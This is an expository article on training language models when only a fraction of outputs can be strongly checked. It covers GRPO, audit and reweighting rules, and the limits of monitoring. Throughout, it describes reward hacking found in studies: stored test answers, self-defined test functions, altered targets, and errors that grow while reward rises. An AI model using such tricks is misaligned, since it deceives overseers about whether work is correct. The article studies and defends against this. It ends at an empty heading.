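# Training AI models when only some outputs can be checked

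## Reward-based training and the cost of checking

Reward-based training, or reinforcement learning, changes an AI model's behaviour by scoring what the model produces and making high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of language models use it after a first phase of training on large amounts of text, both to make the models more helpful in conversation and to improve them at mathematics, programming and other work with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through this kind of training alone. Its score on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

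Reward-based training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Judging an output carefully takes time and money, so developers usually score every output with a quick method and examine only a few carefully, or none. Machine learning, online learning (the theory of making repeated decisions with limited feedback) and the economics of auditing all bear on what a model learns under such partial checking. Most of the experiments date from 2025 and 2026 and use small models, so their results may not carry over to the largest ones.

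### How a reward changes a model

The model in training is the policy. For any prompt, the policy gives a probability to every possible output, and answering means drawing one output from that distribution. The reward is a number that the trainer attaches to the output afterwards, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. A training step then makes a small change to the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its behaviour. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, boils the family known as policy gradients down to one line. With slightly different symbols it reads:

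Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, θ is the set of parameters, and π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives y as an answer to x. ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the parameters to make y more likely. A is the advantage, which is how much better the output scored than average. A positive advantage makes y more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero has no effect. Whether y is correct affects the step only through A, which depends on the process that assigned the reward.

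To say that an output beat the average, the trainer needs an average. In proximal policy optimization, an older method, a separate model estimates it, and that model is typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The trainer samples K outputs for the same prompt, scores each of them, and uses the mean score of the group as the average. In the original version the trainer also divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards typically lie from their mean:

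Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token (word or word fragment) in output i then gets the same advantage. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, but neither depends on whether an output is right.

Suppose four outputs to the same prompt earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Subtracting the mean, 0.5, gives +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation, also 0.5, gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then makes the first two outputs more likely and the last two less likely, with equal weight. If all four outputs had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. Such groups are common. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) put their share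 at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems.

The division is optional, and researchers disagree about it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects that it gives different questions different weights, an effect known as difficulty bias, and a variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division. Under Bay and Yearick's formulas, if one output in a group of eight earns the reward, the multiplier on that prompt's update is 66% of an evenly split group's with the division and 44% without it. Lambert points out that dropping the division therefore reduces the weight of prompts on which only a few outputs succeed, which can be the hardest and most instructive ones. The drawback of keeping it when checking is partial is that a lone success among eight gets an advantage of about +2.65 even if it passed by mistake.

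### Where rewards come from

Rewards for language models come from human ratings, reward models and automatic tests. Human raters score outputs or pick the better of two. A reward model is a second model trained to predict these judgements, and it can then score any number of outputs without further human work. An automatic test applies a rule, such as comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or running a program and checking what it returns.

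Real projects combine these approaches and sometimes use no human judges. For general conversation, DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company, compared each pair four times, with the order of the responses randomised. For mathematics, code and logic, the company relied on automatic tests because its researchers had observed that models being trained learn to exploit reward models during long training, earning reward without doing the task well. For the same reason, they used preference-based rewards for the later model, R1, only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning.

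Any of these sources can serve as a cheap check, which is the test, reward model or quick rating that the trainer applies to every output. A strong check is a more reliable judgement of whether an output is right, but it is too expensive to use on every output. The true reward is what an output would earn if its correctness or quality were fully known.

Lambert describes a prompt that asks for a function fib(n) returning the nth Fibonacci number, with tests that fib(0) equals 0, fib(1) equals 1 and fib(10) equals 55. A program that passes all three tests earns a reward of 1, and any other program earns 0. A correct function passes, but so does a program that just stores those three answers and returns 0 for every other input. A fuller suite that also tested fib(7), which is 13, would catch the faulty program. A wrong output that passes the less thorough check, like this one, is called an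 accepted error, or in many papers a hack.

Suppose the four outputs in the earlier group were answers to this prompt: a correct function, the stored list, and two programs that crash. The supplied tests and the true reward then lead to different updates, calculated here with the division by the standard deviation.

| Output | Reward from the three tests | Advantage | True reward | Advantage under the true reward |
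|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct function | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Stored list | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Crashing program | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Crashing program | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |

Under the three tests, the stored list is reinforced as strongly as the correct function. The error also weakens reinforcement of the correct function, whose advantage falls from 1.73 to 1 because the two share the group's highest reward.

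Lambert thinks models are robust to over-optimisation in domains with automatic tests, meaning that training rarely raises the score while quality stalls or falls. Lambert says this is why most projects in these domains need no reward model. The stored list suggests that this holds only if the tests cover enough inputs. Cheap checks vary greatly in how often they err and in whether they err at random or in a pattern that a policy can learn.

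"Cheap" and "strong" are relative terms. The full test suite is a strong check compared with three assertions, but a cheap one compared with having an engineer spend an afternoon reading the code for security holes.

### Why strong checks run out

The most obvious obstacle is the number of outputs. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, and each step used 16 outputs for each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million scored outputs. A program that compares final answers can easily score them all. An expert who spent ten minutes on each (an assumed figure, and a modest one for difficult work) would need almost 890,000 hours, or about 490 working years of 1,800 hours. The trainer still has to give some reward to the outputs that no expert checks, and the choice of that reward matters.

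Longer tasks also make checking more work. Late in the R1-Zero run, DeepSeek doubled the maximum output length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Comparing a final answer with the correct one is hardly more work when the output is longer, but a person checking the reasoning has to read all of it. When a model works for hours on a software project, the reviewer may also need to understand the surrounding code and the purpose of the change before judging the result.

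AI systems also increase the work waiting for review faster than organisations add reviewers. The best measurements come from software companies and concern ordinary code review, which differs from labelling outputs for training but needs the same scarce expert attention. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer had set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before accepting it. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen to 2.09 times their early 2025 level, measured among the 564 developers with at least three active months. The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the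 load per reviewer roughly doubled.

Human reviewers did not keep up with the pull requests. The share they reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share they commented on fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The company partly replaced human review, a strong check, with AI review, which takes less human effort.

The effect on code quality is harder to measure. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, which counts against a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues note that this measure misses many defects and all gradual decay in the code. The company was also unusually eager to adopt AI tools and didn't cap its spending on them, so they treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

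Open-source projects show a milder pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related code from 224 organisations. Humans reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI use, and this rate held steady over the period. The rate for pull requests with such traces was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that much of it comes from a small number of people who submit a lot of AI-written code.

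Evidence is mixed on whether each review of AI-written code takes more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. A study by He and colleagues at their own company found no extra rounds, but AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge, after adjusting for size.

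### Four budgets

A verification budget is a limit on strong checking. It can limit how many outputs a project checks, how long it examines each one, how many claims it checks within an output, or how soon it gets a verdict.

When expert time is fixed, checking more outputs leaves less time for each. A thousand expert hours allow 6,000 ten-minute checks or 500 two-hour checks. The short checks are much better if ten minutes is enough to spot most errors, but they will miss the errors that matter if those take an hour to find. At the company that He and colleagues studied, both coverage and depth fell, and depth fell further. Humans still looked at 68% of the pull requests in some way, but many of those reviews were approvals without comment.

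Long outputs can contain more claims than a reviewer has time to check. A research summary may contain forty factual statements. If each takes three minutes to verify, a reviewer with half an hour can check ten and must decide what to conclude about the other thirty. Similarly, in mathematics, a check that compares only the final answer examines one line of a solution that may run to hundreds. *DeepSeekMath* also tested the alternative, in which a reward model scores every reasoning step.

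Delay matters because the policy keeps changing while the reviewer works. In the R1-Zero run, DeepSeek generated 8,192 outputs at a time and used them over 16 updates, so even with instant scoring the last batch came from a slightly outdated policy. Trainers can correct for small mismatches by reweighting outputs according to how likely the current policy is to produce them. But if a verdict takes two weeks, the policy may by then have stopped producing that kind of output, or may have produced it many thousands of times with full reward.

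### Too expensive to judge, or impossible to judge

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that the cost of checking deserves more attention than it gets. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to assess an AI system's actions that still work when the system is very smart and knowledgeable. Shlegeris says that people who discuss it mostly imagine actions with properties too subtle for humans to understand. He thinks the more central case is a system whose actions humans could each understand given enough time, but which takes too many actions for humans to spend that long on all of them. Oversight techniques then need to produce better judgements per hour of human time.

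Shlegeris argues that a project that has to oversee many actions will spend far less than its whole budget on any one of them, and that the amount it spends on each determines how subtle a problem it can catch. He expects much of the risk from AI to come from early transformative systems that are not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a system would escape a team that spent the project's entire budget examining it, but very plausible that it would escape the review it would get in practice.

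Shlegeris separates two ways such review can fall short: throughput (too few judgements for the money) and latency (judgements that come too late). Latency is a problem in training, which works worse with delayed labels, and in deployment, where an AI agent may have to wait for someone to approve a risky action. If large models learn more from each label than small ones do, it may be best to train them with far fewer labels and spend much more on each. Shlegeris treats that as an open question and asks for research on how the trade-off between the number of labels and the spending on each changes with model size.

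A contrasting worry is that nobody could judge some outputs, whatever resources they had. Shlegeris accepts that such outputs could exist, and says that for a sufficiently subtle action, there is no difference between lacking the resources for oversight and being unable to do it. In a comment on the post, a reader who agrees with the quantitative picture gives obfuscated arguments as a case where something besides quantity matters. These are long chains of reasoning with a flaw that neither the judge nor an opposing debater can locate.

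The disagreement is partly about how far AI systems will surpass their reviewers, and it affects what extra money can achieve. Choosing which outputs to audit, and how often, helps only if the auditor's verdict is more reliable than the score it replaces. Where no such verdict is available, more audits only produce more guesses. Reviewers often cannot tell whether their verdicts meet that standard. If a reviewer spends an hour on a program and finds no security hole, the program may be safe, or it may have a hole that would take ten hours to find or that no human reviewer would recognise.

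## What reward an unchecked output receives

A trainer who audits a quarter of the passing outputs, applying the strong check to them, still has to put a number on the other three quarters or leave them out of the update. Suppose that the cheap check passes every correct output, so that only passes need auditing, and that a failure earns 0. There are five main ways to treat a pass that nobody has audited:

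- Keep: the output keeps its reward from the cheap check. An audit changes the reward only of the errors it catches.
- Skip: the trainer leaves the output out of the update.
- Confirm: the output earns nothing, because the trainer pays only for outputs that an audit has confirmed.
- Predict: the output earns whatever a model fitted to past audits predicts.
- Reweight: the output keeps its cheap reward, but the trainer enlarges the correction for each error an audit catches, to make up for those that no audit reached. Statisticians call this inverse-propensity weighting.

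### What an accepted error earns under the keep rule

Let p be the audit probability, a the reward for passing, and c the caught-error reward, which an accepted error gets once an audit has exposed it. The error escapes with probability 1 − p and earns a. Otherwise it earns c. Its expected reward is therefore

(1 − p)a + pc

With a = 1, c = 0 and p = 0.25, this comes to 0.75. A correct output always earns 1, but training can only make an approach more likely, and an honest approach sometimes fails. If it succeeds with probability s, it earns s on average. A trick that always passes the initial check therefore earns more on average on every task where honest attempts succeed less than 75% of the time. Auditing half of the passes lowers that threshold to 50%, and a penalty below zero lowers it further.

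In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the keep rule with such a penalty. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on LeetCode programming problems, where a program could pass by defining its own test function, which the grader then ran. A pass earned a reward of 3.5, a well-formed failure 0.5 and a caught error −2.5. The trainer audited a random third of the passes. By the formula, an accepted error earned about 1.52 on average, three times as much as a well-formed failure. In the last ten of 40 training steps, accepted errors made up 46% to 56% of outputs across three runs, compared with 53% in a run without audits. The formula is only a rough guide here, because this training divided advantages by the group's standard deviation.

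### One batch under all five rules

Suppose a policy produces 100 outputs for one prompt: 40 correct outputs, 20 accepted errors and 40 failures. The trainer audits 15 of the 60 passes at random and finds 10 correct outputs and 5 errors, the expected split. The advantages omit the optional division by the standard deviation. The last two columns show the total advantage of the correct outputs and of the accepted errors.

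| Rule | Audited correct (10) | Unaudited correct (30) | Caught error (5) | Unaudited error (15) | Total advantage, correct | Total advantage, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward for all | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +24 | −8 |
| Keep | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +18 | +4 |
| Skip | 1 | left out | 0 | left out | +8.2 | −0.9 |
| Confirm | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +6 | −2 |
| Predict | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | +14 | +2 |
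| Reweight | 1 | 1 | −3 | 1 | +24 | −8 |

Under the keep rule, the accepted errors receive an average reward of 0.75, above the batch mean of 0.55, so training makes them more likely even though the audits caught a quarter of them.

The skip rule gets the direction right but distorts the proportions. All 40 failures stay in the update because the cheap check has already shown they are wrong, while 45 of the 60 passes drop out. As a result, the update pushes against accepted errors only an eighth as hard as against failures, compared with half as hard under the true reward. The trainer can fix this by also dropping three quarters of the failures at random, which leaves a quarter of the true update.

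The confirm rule gives a correct output an average reward of p and an accepted error nothing. Its reward totals are exactly a quarter of the true ones, so the model learns in the right direction but from a weaker signal. However, the 30 unaudited correct outputs score the same as failures, and the update makes each of them slightly less likely. Small groups may provide no signal at all. If each output is correct with probability 0.4 and the trainer audits a quarter of passes, 43% of groups of eight contain no confirmed output. Every output in such a group gets the same reward, so the model learns nothing from it. Under full checking, fewer than 2% of groups would have identical rewards.

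The results of the predict rule depend on the model that makes the predictions. The table uses the simplest possible model, which has learned only that two thirds of audited passes were correct, so it gives every unaudited pass a reward of 0.67. Accepted errors then receive an average reward of 0.5, above the batch mean of 0.4, so training still reinforces them. A model that could distinguish accepted errors from correct outputs would reproduce the full-audit update. It would have to keep distinguishing them as the policy changed, because the predictor is itself a check that training can exploit, as DeepSeek found with its reward models.

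### How reweighting gets the average right

Let r be an output's cheap reward and v the reward it would get after an audit. The trainer pays r if there is no audit and r + (v − r)/p if there is one. The average payment is

(1 − p)r + p[r + (v − r)/p] = r + (v − r) = v

An accepted error has r = 1 and v = 0. With an audit probability of p = 0.25, an audited error receives 1 + (0 − 1)/0.25 = −3, and an unaudited error receives 1. On average, three in four errors go unaudited, so the expected reward for an error is zero. A correct output has v = r = 1 and receives 1, audited or not.

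The idea comes from survey sampling, where a respondent who had a one in four chance of selection counts for four people. It works here if the trainer knows the audit probability of every pass and none of those probabilities is zero. The probabilities can differ, so the trainer can audit suspicious outputs more often and divide their corrections by a larger p. If the trainer never audits some kind of output, its accepted errors keep their full reward. The equality also fails when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, because the size of the correction then affects every advantage in the group.

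### Bias and variance

Bias is the gap between an output's average reward and its true reward. The keep rule is biased. In the example, it gives an accepted error 0.75 too much reward, regardless of batch size. The reweight rule has no bias, but its rewards vary more.

The confirm rule can also give the right reward on average if the trainer multiplies its rewards by 1/p. A confirmed output then gets 4 and every other output gets 0. A tenth of all outputs are both correct and audited, so the mean squared reward is 0.1 × 16 = 1.6. Subtracting the square of the mean, 0.16, gives a variance of 1.44. The variance is 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.24 under full checking and 0.84 under the reweight rule. The confirm rule therefore needs six times as many outputs as full checking to estimate the average reward equally well.

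Both rules start from a guess about each pass and correct it if an audit takes place. The rescaled confirm rule guesses 0 and the reweight rule guesses 1. Writing g for the guess,

variance = variance under full checking + ((1 − p)/p) × mean of (v − g)²

where the mean runs over all outputs and g is 0 for failures. A guess of 0 is wrong about the 40 correct outputs, and a guess of 1 is wrong about the 20 accepted errors. Reweighting is therefore less noisy as long as correct outputs outnumber accepted errors, and the rescaled confirm rule is less noisy once they don't.

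The trainer can also combine prediction with reweighting. Predicting 2/3 for every pass lowers the variance to 0.64. The average stays right even if the prediction is poor, as long as the trainer settled on it before choosing what to audit.

Under the reweight rule, noise grows quickly as audits become rarer. At p = 0.01, a caught error receives −99 and the variance is about 20, more than 80 times the variance under full checking. A larger batch averages out some of this noise but does not reduce the bias of the keep rule.

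### What happened in training

Li and colleagues measured the effect of this noise in Countdown-Code, a set of arithmetic puzzles in which a model can pass by changing the target number in its own solution file. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model, audited 28% of passes and reweighted the corrections, without dividing by the standard deviation. Accepted errors fell below 1% of outputs by the end of all three runs. But accuracy on new problems was 6.1 to 11.8 points lower than with a scheme that used about the same number of audits. That scheme applied a fixed penalty and audited the groups with the fewest passes first.

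On a given batch, reweighting has the same average update as auditing every pass, and full auditing finished within about two points of the better scheme in all three runs. The extra errors therefore don't seem to come from a wrong average update. Li and colleagues attribute most of the loss to randomness in the estimate and to how the trainer allocates audits, though they have not identified which part of the randomness is responsible.

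In one run, they also tried a form of the skip rule that dropped every group without an audit. The policy produced few accepted errors and was about as accurate during training as with the better scheme. But its outputs grew to an average of 1,148 tokens, instead of 749, and on new problems 34.4% of them contained no answer, nearly always because they hit the length limit.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, apply the weighting to the parameter update instead of the reward. They keep the verifier's reward and add a correction that pushes the parameters away from errors the verifier accepted. They estimate this correction from random audits by dividing each caught error's contribution by its audit probability, and they warn that small probabilities make the estimate noisy. They also remove any part of the correction that would change how fast the pass rate grows.

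The test used a model with half a billion parameters and a digit-replacement task in which the initial check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that had those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. With ordinary GRPO, 99.4% of outputs passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, auditing a quarter of the passes gave 95.2% correct outputs, close to the 97.2% from auditing all of them.

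The result did not carry over to Countdown-Code. Li and colleagues adapted the method because the original version ruined the policy within one step, but accepted errors still rose to 65% of outputs in their single run. The adaptation may have contributed to this rise. Even so, the digit task is weak evidence that auditing a small share of outputs will be enough on other tasks.

Giving unlabelled data a reward of zero, as the confirm rule does, has a precedent in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed set of records. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this often worked well, without any model to predict the missing rewards. The zeros introduce bias, but the benefit of the extra records can outweigh it, and reweighting the data reduces the bias. The precedent is weaker for a language model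 that gets one score for a whole answer. A robot's record shows what each action led to even without a reward, but an unaudited answer contains no comparable information to learn from.

### Semi-supervised reinforcement learning

Before language models made the problem of learning from partly visible rewards pressing, Amodei and colleagues described it as semi-supervised reinforcement learning in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), drawing heavily on an informal essay by Paul Christiano, one of the co-authors. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes but is evaluated on all of them. They expected the skip rule, their baseline, to learn very slowly, and proposed several improvements, including the predict rule with less weight on uncertain predictions. As a first experiment, they suggested showing the reward on a random 10% of episodes in simple control tasks, such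 as balancing a pole on a cart, to see whether an agent could learn nearly as fast as with full rewards.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests that rare but reliable rewards might also encourage honest behaviour. In its example, a cleaning robot should learn not to hide a mess under the rug, because doing so breaks the link between the user's reaction and the real reward. Whether the robot learns this depends on how unaudited rooms are rewarded. Suppose the trainer audits a quarter of the rooms and the robot's reward in the rest is the user's approval. If approval is worth 1 and a mess found by audit is worth 0, hiding the mess earns 0.75 on average. The argument holds only if hiding the mess earns no more than leaving it in view.

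One early follow-up, *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with robots that keep learning outside the laboratory, where the reward may depend on things nobody has measured, such as the positions of objects. The most influential follow-up, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a version of the predict rule. Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and trained a reward model on their choices. The agent learned Atari games and simulated robot movement with feedback on less than 1% of its interactions. Training language models on human ratings uses the same approach.

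Theorists have studied missing rewards separately. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) studies a setting in which the agent incurs a penalty each time it observes a reward, and unobserved rewards still count towards its total. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an unobserved reward its own symbol, distinct from zero. For example, if a human supervisor leaves the room, the agent stops receiving rewards, but the task and the rewards the supervisor would have given stay the same. The confirm rule ignores the distinction between an unobserved reward and a reward of zero, so it needs rescaling to get the average right.

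Since late 2025, researchers have revived the semi-supervised approach for language models. *TraPO* (2025) scores outputs against the true answer on labelled problems and by their agreement with the policy's other answers on the rest. It reports results close to full supervision with 10% of the labels. *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the labelled outputs to judge when such self-generated rewards are reliable, and reports beating full supervision with the same share of labels. It also notes that training on self-generated rewards alone collapses severely. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) combines the predict and skip rules. A small classifier trained on a few labels judges the remaining reasoning, and the trainer discards cases where the classifier is unsure, then fine-tunes on the rest instead of using reinforcement learning. The method matches the accuracy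 of training on 10 to 15 times as many labels.

Checking whether a policy's own answers agree takes little effort, but a wrong answer can pass if it is common. For example, *DecomposeRL* (2026), a system for checking claims against documents, has seven reward components, three of which need the correct verdict. On unlabelled claims, one of the three uses the policy's own majority verdict instead, and the other two are void. The majority is usually right when the document settles the matter. But the trainer permanently divides the claims into labelled and unlabelled ones before training, so the audit probability of an unlabelled claim is zero. If the majority verdict on such a claim is wrong, no later label will correct it, and reweighting cannot help. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the trainer instead chooses which unlabelled problems to buy labels for and uses the policy's own answers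 as labels for the others.

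## How accepted errors grow during training

An accepted error that no audit reaches receives the same reward as a correct output. Moya and colleagues show that, as training makes rejected outputs rarer, accepted errors can still grow faster than correct outputs. Their analysis assumes that the check used to accept outputs stays fixed and that training is a smooth process. Under these assumptions, the model can eventually get worse at the task while its reward keeps rising.

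### When reward rises and correctness falls

Every output is correct, an accepted error or rejected. The cheap check gives correct outputs and accepted errors a reward of 1 and rejected outputs a reward of 0, and Moya and colleagues assume that it never rejects a correct output. Let p be the acceptance rate, the probability that an output passes the check. (Here p is not the audit probability.) Let q be the error share, the fraction of accepted outputs that are wrong. Then

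correctness = p(1 − q)

accepted errors = pq

The average reward is p. It depends on how many outputs pass, but not on how many of those are right.

Suppose training raises the acceptance rate, p, from 0.60 to 0.80, while the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, q, rises from 0.5 to 0.7. A trainer who sees only the reward sees it improve by a third. But correctness falls from 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30 to 0.80 × 0.3 = 0.24, and accepted errors nearly double, from 0.30 to 0.56. If q had stayed at 0.5, the extra acceptances would have raised correctness by 0.10, to 0.40. The rise in q lowers correctness by 0.16, which outweighs that gain.

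A growing error share does not always make the model worse. If q had risen only to 0.6, correctness would have gone up slightly, to 0.32. For a small training step, the two effects separate:

change in correctness = (1 − q) × (change in p) − p × (change in q)

Correctness therefore falls when p × (change in q) exceeds (1 − q) × (change in p). In this idealised form of training, the reward never falls, and it rises whenever correctness is changing, so the two move in opposite directions exactly when the inequality holds. If it holds at any point in a run, then some policy in that run earns more reward than an earlier one but is correct less often.

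### Two drivers of the error share

To find out which way q moves, Moya and colleagues compare three directions in the space of the model's parameters. C is the gradient of the log-probability of correct outputs, meaning the direction that raises their probability fastest in proportional terms. E is the same for accepted errors, and N for rejected outputs. The logarithm of the odds q/(1 − q) then changes at the rate

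p(1 − p) × [ q‖E − C‖² + (E − C) · (C − N) ]

Here ‖E − C‖² is the squared length of the difference between E and C. The dot product is positive if its two directions broadly agree and negative if they oppose. Since p(1 − p) is positive when some outputs pass and some fail, the sign of the sum in brackets determines whether the error share grows.

The term q‖E − C‖², called hack bias, describes how errors reinforce themselves in proportion to their share. If a batch contains three accepted errors and one correct output, all four get the same advantage, so training reinforces the errors, taken together, three times as much as the correct output. In the simplest example, the policy chooses between one correct output, one accepted error and one rejected output, each with its own adjustable score. The error share then grows exactly when q is above one half, so training increases the lead of whichever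 accepted output is already more common.

The other term, (E − C) · (C − N), is called correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the changes that make the policy prefer correct outputs to rejected ones also make it prefer accepted errors to correct outputs. In the Fibonacci example, a stored list of three answers passed the tests. Suppose that rejected programs seldom treat fib(0) and fib(1) as special cases, correct programs usually do, and the stored list contains only special cases. A policy that learns to write special cases will fail less often, but this learning favours the stored list over the correct function. Leakage can also be negative. If rejected programs and stored lists are both short and correct functions are longer, learning to avoid rejection favours the correct functions.

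Moya and colleagues tested the formula in a simulated problem small enough for them to calculate every probability exactly. It had eight prompts, 48 possible outputs for each prompt and four trainable parameters. One feature of the outputs averaged +1 for accepted errors and −1 for correct outputs. The researchers varied this feature's average for rejected outputs and started each run with p = 2/3 and q = 0.3.

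| Feature average of rejected outputs | Hack bias at the start | Leakage at the start | Sum | Correctness as reward rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 1.2 | +1 | +2.2 | Rose briefly, then fell |
| −0.5 | 1.2 | −1 | +0.2 | Rose, then fell later |
| +0.5 | 1.2 | −3 | −1.8 | Rose throughout |

The three cases had the same check, accepted outputs and starting rates, and differed only in the kind of output the policy was learning to avoid.

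Whether q grows also depends on its starting value. Rearranging the formula shows that q grows when it exceeds −(E − C) · (C − N) / ‖E − C‖², which is 0.25 at the start of the middle case. Runs of that case with an initial q of 0.1 improved in both reward and correctness, while runs that started at 0.5 lost correctness throughout. The threshold applies only to the current policy, because C, E and N all change during training.

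Flawed checks in real training have led to both outcomes. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, language models had to infer a rule from labelled examples, but the check tested only whether their labels were correct, so training taught them shortcuts instead of the rule. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that reward and true performance diverged from about step 250.

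*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a milder case, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on Python problems whose original tests accepted some wrong programs. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, with no matching difference on held-out problems. Gupta and Joshi report that the accepted errors did not grow over 800 steps. Both terms of the formula contain E − C, which may explain this. A program that misses a rare case looks much like a correct one, so most parameter changes that favour one also favour the other, and the error share hardly changes.

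### The limits of the training record

A trainer who suspects that errors are spreading might look for signs of it in the logs. Moya and colleagues ask what the most complete logs could achieve, and start from three premises:

- The training record holds every prompt, output and verdict of the cheap check, along with the policy's parameters, its gradients and anything else computed from these. It contains no other information about correctness.
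- Which outputs are right is settled before training starts and does not change.
- Rejected outputs are wrong, but any accepted output could be right or wrong. Every labelling of the accepted outputs remains possible.

Suppose a prompt asks when a bridge opened, and the check only confirms that the answer is a year. The policy answers 1887 in 40% of cases, 1889 in 20%, and something other than a year in the remaining 40%. Training starts from this policy in two possible worlds, one where the bridge opened in 1887 and one where it opened in 1889. Given the same random draws, the policy produces the same output in both worlds, so the check returns the same verdict and the trainer makes the same update. The next step therefore also starts from the same policy in both, and the two training records stay identical however long training lasts.

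A monitor that reads only the record cannot be guaranteed to detect errors. The record could be the same whether a bridge opened in 1887, opened in 1889, or opened to trains in 1887 and to pedestrians in 1889. In the first two cases one of the dates is wrong, but in the third both count as correct. Since the record is the same in all three, the monitor is equally likely to raise the alarm whether or not there are errors.

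No monitor can be guaranteed to identify the errors either, even if it knows that some exist. If a labelling contains both correct outputs and accepted errors, swapping the two groups gives another labelling that fits the record equally well and also contains errors. The monitor gives the same verdict on 1889 under both labellings, so it is right under exactly one of them. If it guesses at random, its error probabilities under the two labellings add up to 1, so under at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

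A trainer could still hope to reduce errors without identifying each one. Moya and colleagues use the term selective control for making accepted errors less likely without making correct outputs less likely. The swap rules this out too. If the bridge opened in 1887, the correction has to make 1889 less likely without making 1887 less likely. If it opened in 1889, the correction has to do the opposite. The trainer sees the same record in either case and so makes the same correction, which cannot meet both requirements.

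The same limit applies to common safeguards that use no information about correctness. One of these penalises the policy for drifting from a reference copy, with the drift usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, K. The policy's probability of accepted errors can then differ from the reference's by at most √(K/2), so a divergence of 0.02 allows a change of up to 10 percentage points. But the change can be an increase or a decrease, and if the policy has become more accurate than the reference, the penalty pushes it back towards the reference's higher error rate.

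In the simulated problem, Moya and colleagues also penalised the size of the reward gradient and scored each run under both the original labelling and its swap. Changing the weight of the penalty only changed which labelling benefited. With a light penalty, control was not selective at any recorded moment under the original labelling, but it was selective at more than half of them under the swap. With the heaviest penalty, control was selective at under a quarter of recorded moments under the original labelling and at none under the swap.

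### How far the assumptions hold

In practice, checks usually change during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two language models from Xiaomi, describes regular audits of the steps that AI agents took during training. The developers used the findings to repair the training environments, and an automated grader set the reward for confirmed errors to zero before advantages were calculated. The share of confirmed errors stayed below 2% throughout, but this figure excludes errors that the grader failed to recognise. Such repairs can cause previously accepted errors to be rejected even when the policy has not changed, and the growth formula does not cover this effect. The repairs also add information about correctness, so the impossibility results no longer fully apply.

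The assumption that checks never reject correct outputs is often false. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct and had been rejected most often because of differences in language, formatting or notation. The growth formula still holds among accepted outputs if C refers only to the correct outputs that pass. Total correctness becomes harder to predict, because it also falls when the policy stops producing correct answers that the check rejects. The impossibility results still hold, since allowing false rejections only adds to the labellings a monitor has to consider.

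The analysis uses exact gradient flow, a smooth process that takes infinitely small steps along the true average gradient of the reward. Practical training takes finite steps based on a few sampled outputs. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also gives prompts different weights, so the update doesn't follow the gradient of the acceptance rate even on average. In the simulated problem, taking finite steps changed the quantities of interest by only about 0.01 at the largest learning rate tested. That comparison used exact gradients, so it didn't test the effect of sampling noise. The arguments about detection and identification don't depend on gradient flow, because they apply to any training procedure that uses only the record.

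### Knowledge from outside the record

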